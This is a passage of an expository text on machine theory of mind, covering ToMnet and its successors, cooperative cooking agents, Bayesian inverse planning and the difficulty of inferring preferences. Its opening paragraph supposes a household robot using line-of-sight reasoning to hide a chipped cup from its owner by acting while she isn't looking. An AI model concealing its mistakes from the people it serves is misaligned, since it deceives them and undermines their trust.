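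A robot can also use the same geometry against the person. Breazeal and colleagues mention a robot from Trafton's group that used perspective taking to play hide and seek. A good hiding place is one the seeker can't see, and the robot can find it with the same line-of-sight test that shows that the second box is hidden behind the screen. A household robot that had chipped Ruth's cup could use that test to choose a moment when she wasn't looking.

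## ToMnet: a neural network that learns to predict the agents it watches

Leonardo could recognise a person's goal only if its designers had put the matching task in its repertoire, and it used a formula they had written to work out what the person could see. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. ToMnet had no built-in line-of-sight test, list of goals or rule that agents act sensibly. It received records of simulated agents moving around small grids, and its main task was to predict what each agent would do.

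People predict strangers fairly well without knowing anything about their neurons. They describe one another in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, which are useful simplifications. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a machine to find its own simplifications instead of taking them from its designers.

### Practising on strangers

In the corridor example, the robot could interpret the woman's first step only because it already knew that she moves toward her favourite drink nine times in ten. ToMnet has to learn such regularities. It does so by meta-learning, or learning to learn, which here means training on many agents so that it can quickly learn to predict a new one.

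In each training example, the network receives records of one agent's behaviour in a few past episodes and the beginning of a new episode on a new grid, and has to predict how the new episode continues. It receives the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any label that identifies it. Training compares the prediction with what the agent did and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the agent's actual behaviour.

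ToMnet has three parts. The character net handles the past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds the lists together:

character embedding = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + …

The mental state net handles the current episode, and it uses the character embedding to interpret what has happened so far:

mental state embedding = g(current episode so far, character embedding)

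The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will eventually consume each object, and a map of the cells the agent will probably visit. Later visits count for less on this map. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a visit ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one now.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. They hold what the agents have in common, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call a general theory of mind. The embeddings change with each agent and hold what is particular to it. The weights therefore correspond to the robot's starting odds on tea and coffee, and the embeddings to its odds after the woman has moved.

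### Agents that move at random

The agents in the simplest experiment had no goals. Each had five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and a fixed probability of taking each one, wherever it was on the grid. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its shape here depends on a single number, α. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent puts almost all its probability on one action, while at 3 most agents spread it more evenly.

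Bayes' rule takes a simple form in this case. If an agent has acted N times and has chosen a certain action n times, the probability that it chooses that action next is

P = (α + n) / (5α + N)

This is what an observer would predict if it had seen each action α times before it started watching. After an agent moves left once, the probability that it moves left again is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 if α is 0.01, but only 4/16 = 0.25 if α is 3.

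| Times the agent has moved left, out of as many moves | Next move is left, α = 0.01 | Next move is left, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The researchers did not give the network this formula. For each value of α, they trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents, with at most ten past moves from each, and its predictions came close to the formula's. A ToMnet trained only on agents with an α of 0.01 made worse predictions about agents with other values of α, as expected from the table. After one move to the left, it would predict another with near certainty, but agents with an α of 3 repeat a move only a quarter of the time on average.

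The researchers then mixed the two populations, and the network learned to work out which kind of agent it was watching. Two moves provide a lot of evidence. Any first move has a probability of 0.2 in both populations, so it does not help distinguish them. The probability that the second move repeats the first is 0.96 for an agent with an α of 0.01 and 0.25 for an agent with an α of 3. Starting from even odds, the posterior for α = 0.01 after a repeat is therefore 0.96/(0.96 + 0.25), or about 0.79. If the second move differs, the posterior for α = 3 is about 0.95. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not find this result surprising, but they wanted to show that modelling another agent begins as a problem of inference, which a network can learn to solve from examples.

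### Goals, costs and three species

The next agents had goals. Each grid had 11 × 11 cells, some randomly placed walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ended when the agent consumed one of the objects. Each agent had its own reward for each object, between 0 and 1, and one object usually accounted for nearly all of the total. Agents lost 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They could see the whole grid and always took the best route for their own rewards.

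Given one complete past episode of an agent, the network could predict that agent's next step, chosen object and route on a new grid. When it received only isolated moves from past episodes, its predictions improved with more moves. With no past moves, it still predicted behavior common to all agents in the population, such as leaving a corner or taking the only object within reach.

In a further test, a fifth of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 per step. No object was worth more than 1, so a favourite was never worth two extra steps, and these agents generally went for the closest object. The network learned to tell the two groups apart from a single episode. If an agent had gone a long way for the orange object, the network predicted that it would seek out that object from anywhere on a new grid. If an agent had taken a nearby green object, the network mostly predicted that it would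 again take something close by. People reason in the same way when they conclude that someone likes tea because she walked past the coffee to get it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then turned to three species of agents whose policies were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error. These agents earned a reward for visiting a particular cell, the subgoal, and then consuming their favourite object. Blind agents received no information about the grid, only their own last action and reward. Sighted agents without memory saw a 5 × 5 window around themselves and reacted only to what was in it. Sighted agents with memory saw the same window and could also use what they had seen earlier. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones.

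The network was not told which species an agent belonged to, but it correctly predicted that blind agents would go straight until they hit a wall, sighted agents without memory would take objects as they came across them, and sighted agents with memory would explore and look for the subgoal. The researchers also measured how much each part of the network contributed, using the loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the action the agent actually took). Lower is better. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability.

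| Parts in use | Loss on new agents | Typical probability of the true action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| With both, but another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.18 |

Guessing evenly among five actions would give a loss of 1.61, so the network did slightly worse than guessing when it was given the wrong agent's character. This shows how heavily it relied on its records of individual agents.

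To find out what the character embedding contained, the researchers penalized the network for each bit of information it kept there, so that it would keep only what improved its predictions. Four of the embedding's eight numbers then carried information, two about the agent's species and two about its favourite object. The network also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one that explored by keeping to the left-hand wall and one that kept to the right-hand wall.

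### The Sally-Anne test on a grid

For agents to hold false beliefs, something has to change out of their sight. Each time an agent reached the subgoal, the four other objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window notices a swap only within two cells of itself, so a swap further away doesn't affect its next move.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built the test from these swaps. An agent that prefers the blue object sees it, then walks away to the subgoal. Just before the agent turns back, the objects may trade places. ToMnet receives the whole grid, including the blue object's new position. It had trained on 40 sighted agents with memory, and the test used 40 others. The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the probability that the agent would head back to where it had last seen the blue object. This probability fell sharply when the swap happened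 in the agent's view and did not change when it happened out of view. ToMnet predicted the same pattern. It also correctly predicted that an agent would change course later, once it reached the old position and found something else there.

ToMnet's predictions did not match the agents' behaviour exactly. The agents saw nothing beyond the edge of their window, but the network learned a soft boundary and gave some probability to changes in behaviour after swaps the agents could not have seen. A line-of-sight calculation avoids this mistake if its measurements are good. However, ToMnet could learn how far different agents see, whereas Leonardo's designers had to set the width of a person's field of view themselves. When the researchers mixed agents with windows of different sizes, the network had to work out each agent's range from its past behaviour, and it predicted that agents with small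 windows would miss more swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained another ToMnet on the same agents without any swaps, so it never encountered an agent with an out-of-date picture of the grid. To their surprise, its predictions on the test were qualitatively the same. They concluded that an observer can learn to represent others' false beliefs just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and that this does not depend on anything special about ToMnet's design.

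The result also allows a simpler explanation. Even without swaps, the network could learn that an agent's moves depend on what is near it and on what it passed earlier. It would then not expect a distant change to alter the agent's course, and that may be all the test requires. *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019), a review of robot designs, makes a similar objection to ToMnet as a whole, arguing that the network recognises patterns of behaviour and that the same method could be applied to passive objects.

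A ToMnet trained on rolling balls would learn to predict rolling balls. Rabinowitz and colleagues would not see this as a flaw, because they judge a model of another agent by the predictions and plans it makes possible, regardless of whether it resembles the agent's inner workings. A robot that has moved Ruth's cup can tell that she needs a warning just by predicting that she will go back to the table. But the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to extract from the network any belief that will not soon affect the agent's behaviour.

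### Beliefs as training labels

To remedy this, they trained the agents to report their beliefs. At every step, each agent gave a probability for every possible location of each object and for the object being absent, which makes 122 numbers per object. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. It predicted false reports more often for agents with small windows, though again with a soft boundary.

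The reports have two weaknesses as evidence about belief. First, they did not drive the agents' actions. The report and the action were separate readings of the same memory, so what an agent would report if asked could in principle differ from what guides its moves. Second, and more seriously, nobody can supply 122 correct numbers for what Ruth believes about her cup. Rabinowitz and colleagues concede that the method will probably not scale in its present form, because an observer in the real world has no such access to other minds. They suggest that people may learn from their access to some of their own mental states, although that evidence may be biased. Predicting someone's beliefs about everything is also not feasible.

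The researchers list other limits. They worked only with gridworlds. The observer saw everything, so it never had to infer information that only the agent had. It also watched without acting, so its predictions had no effect on anything. Training also took a lot of data. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who notes that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. By his calculation, an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Other methods can work with less data. *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* describes an observer based on a psychological theory of how people use remembered experience to make decisions. It predicts what agents will do on new grids after a few samples of their behaviour, and passes a gridworld false-belief test.

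### Wants that never show

Each blind agent had a favourite object, which the designers had assigned it a reward for reaching. But the blind agents could not see any objects, so the favourite had no effect on where they went. The researchers turned each trained agent into four, with different favourites, by relabelling the colours in what it saw. Relabelling changes nothing for a blind agent, so all four versions have exactly the same policy.

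The network handled this correctly. For blind agents, the two numbers representing the favourite object stayed at their default values, so the network predicted how blind agents behave in general, which was the best prediction available. An observer trained only on sighted agents would probably have mistaken whatever object a blind agent bumped into for that agent's favourite, and made worse predictions.

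But the golden rule also protects people who cannot act on their wants. Suppose Ruth has had a stroke and can neither reach for her cup nor speak. If a robot with a ToMnet watched her for a year, it would still have only the average for people in her condition to go on. That average may be a good guide to whether she wants water, but it won't reveal that she would like her mother's cup on the bedside table, where she can see it. Records from before the stroke might help, if anyone had kept them.

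More training would not solve the problem, because ToMnet learns from its errors in predicting behaviour. A want that never affects behaviour causes no such errors, so training does not lead the network to represent it, and the penalty on information favours leaving it out. The default values at least show that the network has learned nothing specific to Ruth, and a robot could treat them as a reason to ask her family. A robot that used only the final predictions could mistake the average for a fact about her.

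### Successors that learn from labels

Several groups have since extended ToMnet. According to Mao and colleagues, Chuang and colleagues built ToMnet+ in 2020, which inferred agents' social preferences, meaning whom they preferred to approach, from their behaviour.

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to the prediction net. In Trait-ToM, the network that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, a second network uses the embedding to generate some of the prediction net's weights, so each observed agent in effect gets its own predictor. The observed agents had to fetch a key and take it to a door of their favourite colour. They differed in how far they could see and in whether they searched at random or by checking one guess after another. At each step they had one of three intentions: to find something, go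 to it or pick it up.

When both networks trained on a mixture of agents, Trait-ToM identified the intentions of the agents that checked guesses 82% of the time, against 76% for ToMnet. It predicted their next actions only slightly better, at 61% against 60%. Both networks did much worse when they trained on one type of agent at a time, without returning to earlier types, which is closer to how people meet one another. In the harder of two such sequences, accuracy on the same agents' intentions fell to 55% for Trait-ToM and 47% for ToMnet. The new design helped, but training on a mixture of agents made a bigger difference.

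These figures depend on labels, because the agents reported their current intentions to the observer during training, much as the earlier agents had reported their beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues also had an assistant use the predictions to help an agent whose door had moved after the agent picked up the key. The assistant could give instructions, which the agent always followed, but it received a penalty for each one. The assistant succeeded more often and gave fewer instructions with Trait-ToM's predictions than with ToMnet's.

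### Partners in a simulated kitchen

ToMnet's observer did not act, but more recent work puts similar networks inside agents that have to coordinate with a partner. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, explain that most agents that learn together treat one another as part of the environment. This simplifies learning, but they expect that agents would complement their teammates better by explicitly inferring their goals. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a conceptual design for a world model with a separate part for the teammate, so that an agent could imagine how different partners would respond to it.

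The usual test for such agents is Overcooked, a simulated kitchen based on a video game. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) put a version of ToMnet inside one of the cooks, which had only its own partial observations. The network predicted the partner's next action and what the partner liked and disliked. A planner used the network's embeddings to generate a plan for both cooks, and the cook replanned whenever events departed too far from the plan. The partners had seven reward functions. A "server", for example, gained points for delivering soup and lost points for picking up onions.

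The table gives average scores per episode. In the "familiar" condition, the cook had records of four past episodes with the same type of partner. In the "unfamiliar" condition, it had no records and had to learn about the partner during the episode.

| Cook | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no extra information | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Planner that has its own role | 14.2 | 14.2 |
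| Planner that has its own role and the embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Cook without a planner, trained with this type of partner | 42.0 | not applicable |
| Cook without a planner, trained with a random type of partner | not applicable | 10.4 |

With a familiar partner, adding the embeddings to a planner that had its own role raised the score by about two thirds, to a little over one soup per episode, though cooks that had trained together scored much higher. With an unfamiliar partner, most of the gain disappeared, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Yet by late in the episode, the network gave an unfamiliar partner's true type an average probability of up to 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues suspect that the planner could not make good use of this information because it had learned only from pairs that had trained together and had always had past episodes to draw on.

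Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* by preparing the responses in advance. They train ten partners, group them by how well they cook with one another, and train a specialist cook for each group. One network per group predicts what a partner from that group would intend, and another predicts the intentions of partners in general. During the game, the agent adds up the differences between each group's predictions and the general ones, then uses the specialist for the closest group.

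Ni and colleagues compared this agent with a single cook that had trained with all ten original partners, testing both with ten new ones. The adaptive agent matched or beat the single cook in six of seven kitchens when both players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. The agent used a list of 44 intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the simulation supplied the correct labels. Versions with 11 or 6 intentions did only slightly worse, as did one that predicted the six basic actions instead, which suggests that most of the benefit came from recognising the partner's style and little from the detail of the labels. Ni and colleagues warn that too coarse a list can lump different strategies together.

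Similar methods are now used with language models. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), a model first produces a few special tokens that stand for its partner's likely reasoning, and then decides what to do. It has to predict that reasoning because the partner's private information is available only during training. The tests include a negotiation in which each side has private preferences, a competitive game, and Overcooked. Some test partners come from model families that were absent from training.

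The partners in these kitchens are programs, and the labels come from inside the programs or from the simulation. Sequeira and colleagues plan to learn from human data next, but there is no list of a person's reward weights to use as labels. Following the golden rule also requires knowing how large each weight is, and ToMCAT's network learns only whether a partner's weight is positive, negative or zero. The server loses 5 points for picking up an onion and 1 point for putting one in the pot, but both weights are labeled negative. A cook that wanted to spare its partner the worse job could not tell from the labels which one that was.

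ToMCAT's planner receives the cook's own role and embeddings of its partner, but nothing that counts the partner's losses against a plan. The cook can predict that the server will avoid the onions and plan around that, but if its best plan left the server to fetch them, the server's 5-point loss would not count against that plan.

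## Bayesian inverse planning: inferring beliefs and desires from movement

ToMnet had to be trained on many agents before it could predict that a new one would head for what it liked. Bayesian inverse planning instead assumes from the start that agents plan more or less sensibly to get what they want, and infers which beliefs and desires would have led such a planner to do what the agent just did. It can therefore learn something from a new agent's first step.

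Cognitive scientists at MIT developed this approach to explain how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare understanding actions to vision. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Planning likewise turns goals into movements, and an observer has to recover the goals from them. Many goals can produce the same movement, so the observer also needs prior expectations about which goals are likely.

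### From wants to steps and back

The observer first needs a forward model, a program that predicts what an agent with given beliefs and desires would do. In its full form, the modelled agent perceives what is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses an action. The choice is only roughly rational. The usual rule, known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality, gives an action *a* the probability

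P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / (sum of exp(β · Q(a′)) over all available actions a′)

Q(a) is how well the agent expects to do if it takes action *a* and acts sensibly afterward, given its beliefs and desires. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action. At any β above 0, it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

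Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of beliefs and desires it is considering, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a man stands in a corridor with apples (A) four steps to his left and bread (B) six steps to his right. A step left would leave him 3 steps from the apples and 7 from the bread, and a step right would leave him 5 steps from each. If every step costs him one point, Q is minus the number of steps still to go. (The step he is taking now costs the same either way, so it cancels out.) With β = 1, the probability that he steps left is

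if he wants the apples: e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−5) = 0.881

if he wants the bread: e^−7 / (e^−7 + e^−5) = 0.119

Starting from even odds, one step left raises the probability that the agent wants the apples to 0.881. A second step left raises it to 0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²), or 0.982.

In the earlier example of the corridor with tea and coffee, we assumed that the woman steps toward her favourite drink nine times in ten. Here the planner calculates that probability, which would change if a wall were in the way.

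### An agent who may be mistaken

The man may also be wrong about where things are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has the two places swapped in his mind. His step left now fits two stories. Either he wants the apples and knows where they are, or he wants the bread and thinks it is on the left. After one step, the posterior for the apples is

(0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119) / 1 = 0.805

The divisor is 1 because this figure and the corresponding one for the bread, 0.195, add up to 1. The table gives the probabilities of all four combinations. The last column assumes that the man can see the left-hand place once he is two steps from it, and that he then turns around and takes two steps back.

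| What he wants and believes | Before he moves | One step left | Two steps left | Two left, then two back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, and knows where they are | 0.45 | 0.793 | 0.884 | 0.124 |
| Apples, but has the places swapped | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Bread, and knows where it is | 0.45 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.124 |
| Bread, but has the places swapped | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.752 |

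Until the man can see the left-hand place, his steps toward it cannot raise the posterior probability that he wants the apples above 0.9. The steps show where he is heading, but not what he expects to find there. When he turns back after seeing the apples, he probably wants something else, because an agent who wanted them would have no reason to leave.

### Aliens in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested the simpler version of the model, which assumes that agents know the whole layout and so leaves out beliefs. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a 17-by-9 grid, past a wall, toward one of three places marked A, B and C. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier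 point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared people's ratings with four models. The first assumes a single fixed goal, the second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a stop, or subgoal, before the final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that considers only the most recent movement. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

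| Model of the alien | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, since most paths led fairly directly to one goal. It failed when the alien's earlier moves mattered. When an alien went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people concluded that it was probably not heading for B, because the gap was the shorter way there. A few steps later, when the alien's latest moves were equally consistent with A and B, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb rated the two about equal.

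No model matched people best in all three experiments. When people had to explain a turn, they seem to have assumed that goals could change, and when an alien kept passing through the same square from different starting points, they seem to have assumed that it was stopping there on the way. Any path fits some list of stops perfectly, so the model that allows stops gives longer lists a lower prior probability and infers a stop only when the detour is long or repeated.

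The results do not settle the dispute between theory and simulation. The observer could be inverting a theory of how rational agents behave or running its own planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues proposed to test this by measuring how people plan for themselves and checking whether those habits predict how they interpret others.

### The food trucks

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs to the model. Its example is Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that even a small chance justified the walk. A strong desire with a weak belief produces the same walk as a weaker desire with a strong belief, so the observer has to infer the two together.

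*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene in which a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From the door he sees the Korean truck in the nearer spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though it never appeared in the scene.

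The model reproduces this inference with a longer version of Bayes' rule. For a single action it is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Pr means probability, and P is the percept, what the student sees. S is the situation, D his desires, A his action, and B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after he looks. From right to left, the formula gives the prior, the probability of what he sees from where he stands, the probability that seeing it changes his beliefs in a certain way, and the probability that he then acts as he did. The model represents his desires as a separate reward for eating at each truck, and subtracts a small fixed amount for each step he takes.

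In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw 19 paths through a space with three food carts that only the walker could see, and had to work out which cart stood where. They knew that the walker liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that the first two might be closed. In one scenario, the walker looked north, went far enough to look west, and came back to eat at the north cart. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west but closed, which matched the model's inference.

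Among the rival models, "TrueBelief" assumes that the walker knows where everything is, and "NoCost" assumes that walking takes no effort. "MotionHeuristic" does not represent mental states. It only converts movements toward or away from places into ratings, using weights fitted to the participants' answers.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
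| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model did well on everything. NoCost failed on beliefs because an observer can infer from a detour what the student hoped to find only if walking takes effort. MotionHeuristic predicted beliefs as well as the full model, but it needed new weights for each experiment (10 for the first and 48 for the second), and its belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each.

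Unlike Leonardo, an observer that inverts a planner can infer what is behind a wall from the way somebody turns back after looking.

These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, which can't be checked for accuracy because the student is a triangle on a screen with no real beliefs or desires. The researchers also chose β to fit the participants' answers. They left five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios out of the analysis because no beliefs or desires would make the student's path sensible under the model. In those five, the student took a longer route to look at the far spot when a shorter one was open to him. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate one another's rationality, in which case a model that matches human judgments will make the same mistake.

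### Helpers and hinderers

All these agents want objects, but an agent can also want another agent to succeed or fail. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, express this by making one agent's reward depend on another's:

reward of agent j = ρ × (expected reward of agent i) − cost of j's own action

The weight ρ measures how much *j* cares about *i*'s reward relative to its own effort. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Suppose moving a boulder out of the way takes effort that lowers *j*'s reward by 3 points and raises *i*'s expected reward by 2. A helper with a ρ of 1 leaves the boulder where it is, since 2 − 3 is negative, but one with a ρ of 2 moves it. An observer who sees *j* move the boulder can infer that *j* is a helper and that its ρ is probably above 1.5. The observer must infer *i*'s goal at the same time, because moving the boulder helps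 only if *i* is trying to get past.

In the experiment, 20 adults watched a large and a small agent move around a maze with a flower and a tree in it. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the scenarios, a boulder. The small agent's moves failed about 40% of the time. Participants said whether the large agent was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. They judged 24 scenarios, each stopped at four points.

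Overall, the inverse planning model's correlation with participants' answers was 0.83, against 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The gap was wider for judgments of whether the large agent was helping or hindering, at 0.73 against 0.44. By the end of the videos, the inverse planning model and the participants favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 scenarios. When the researchers fitted the cue model to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on the others, its correlation fell to 0.42. The same push can help or hinder depending on where it happens, so no fixed set of movements identifies either one.

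People and the model sometimes disagreed at the early stopping points. In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a single step toward a flower it had almost reached. People saw this as a clear sign of help, but the model did not infer help, because the small agent was about to get there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Under the formula, a helper also has no reason to act when the other agent has no real chance of success, although people often help with a hopeless cause. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) uses a Bayesian model alongside experiments with ten-month-olds, and argues that even infants judge helpers by the mental states behind their actions.

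Ullman and colleagues' formula comes closer than anything else in this area of research to the version of the golden rule that says to treat others as they want to be treated. The helper values the other agent's reward as that agent does, and when ρ, the weight on that reward, is 1, it counts the other's gains and losses as much as its own costs. But a hinderer needs the same model of the other agent, because it has to know what that agent wants in order to block it. The helper and the hinderer differ only in the sign of ρ, which is positive for the helper and negative for the hinderer.

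### Any desire can explain any action

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the agent is roughly rational. In the corridor, the posterior for the apples after one step left is 1 / (1 + e^−2β), so the observer's conclusion varies with the β it assumes.

| β the observer assumes | Apples, after one step left | Apples, after two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
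| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

An agent with a β of −1 tends to do the opposite of what would achieve his goal. An observer that assumed this would conclude from the same two steps that the man wanted bread. If the observer gave even odds to β being 1 or −1, it would stay at 50% however far he walked.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour in every situation cannot tell from that alone which pair (p, R) produced it. For every R, some planner fits the behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour seen.

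Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this does not help. They construct three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- the man wants nothing and just walks the way he walks;
- he gets a reward for each thing he does at the moment he does it, and always takes the largest immediate reward;
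- he gets a penalty for each thing he does, and always takes the worst option.

All three fit perfectly, and a realistic account of a person with particular wants and biases takes a longer program to describe. Even if the observer rules out these three, every sensible pair (p, R) has a counterpart with both signs reversed that takes hardly any more code. For example, the hypothesis that a man hates apples and plans to get what he hates is almost as simple as the hypothesis that he wants apples and plans well.

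The argument is not fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. Still, the conclusion is hard to avoid, and it matters for a machine that acts on what it infers, because serving the reversed reward function would be about the worst thing the machine could do for the man. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners that it cannot get from observation.

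Softmax is one such assumption, and it fails when a person's mistakes are systematic, because these don't average out over many observations as random slips do. In the corridor, every step left multiplies the odds on the apples by e², or about 7.4, so if a person makes the same mistake three times, the observer puts odds of about 400 to 1 on a desire that the person may not have. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses softmax to run inverse planning on situations described in words, but acknowledges that softmax accounts only for deviations that are not systematic.

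### Planners that run out of thought

One response is to model how people plan imperfectly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) looks at agents that collect gems behind locked doors. One agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem when it should have collected the two keys at the bottom of the maze, and its plan fails. If an observer measures Q in steps to the goal, as in the corridor, softmax gives that move zero probability for any agent that wants the blue gem, because the gem can no longer be reached. The observer then rules out the correct goal. A person watching would understand at once what the agent wanted, and even eighteen-month-olds offer help to adults whose plans have failed.

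Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace the noisy but all-knowing agent with one that thinks for a limited time. The agent searches ahead through possible moves, favouring states that took little effort to reach and look close to the goal. It stops after exploring a random number of states, which is rarely very small or very large. It then carries out the partial plan it has found and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Stopping the search too early can lead the agent to use the key too soon.

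The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each new action, it extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to hypotheses whose plans match what the agent did. It regularly drops unlikely hypotheses, but it can bring back a dropped goal if the agent turns up near it. This saves computation because the observer never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. On a range of planning problems, the method outperformed Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

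Better priors over goals also help. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* gives higher prior probability to goals closer to the agent. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list of goals that all the earlier observers start from. As someone spells a word with lettered blocks, its observer proposes possible words based on the blocks already in place, then tests them by inverse planning. When the person puts an *i* on top of an *n*, "pink" becomes a candidate. Later systems use language models to write the hypotheses.

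None of this avoids the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a limited planner is still a normative assumption, though a more realistic one than softmax. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, which suggests that people share such assumptions and that a designer could try to copy them. Researchers can also study the planner separately by giving people a known goal. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) told each player which treasure chest to fetch and paid them for the points they had left at the end. This still assumes that the players wanted the money, but few people would dispute that.

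Participants in that study shared a maze with a computer-controlled player who knew which wizards held the amulets needed to pass certain barriers. At each turn, a participant could either watch this player take a step, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one. The model of the participants infers the other player's goal, simulates what that player will do next, and keeps watching only while the information is worth the penalty. Across 54 game layouts, the number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number the 206 participants watched. Participants finished in 37.9 steps on average and the model in 37.2, while an observer that always watched to the end took 46.4.

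The experiment also shows that modeling other people well requires little concern for them. When the other player's route could not help participants find their own treasure, most did not watch it at all, and neither did the model.

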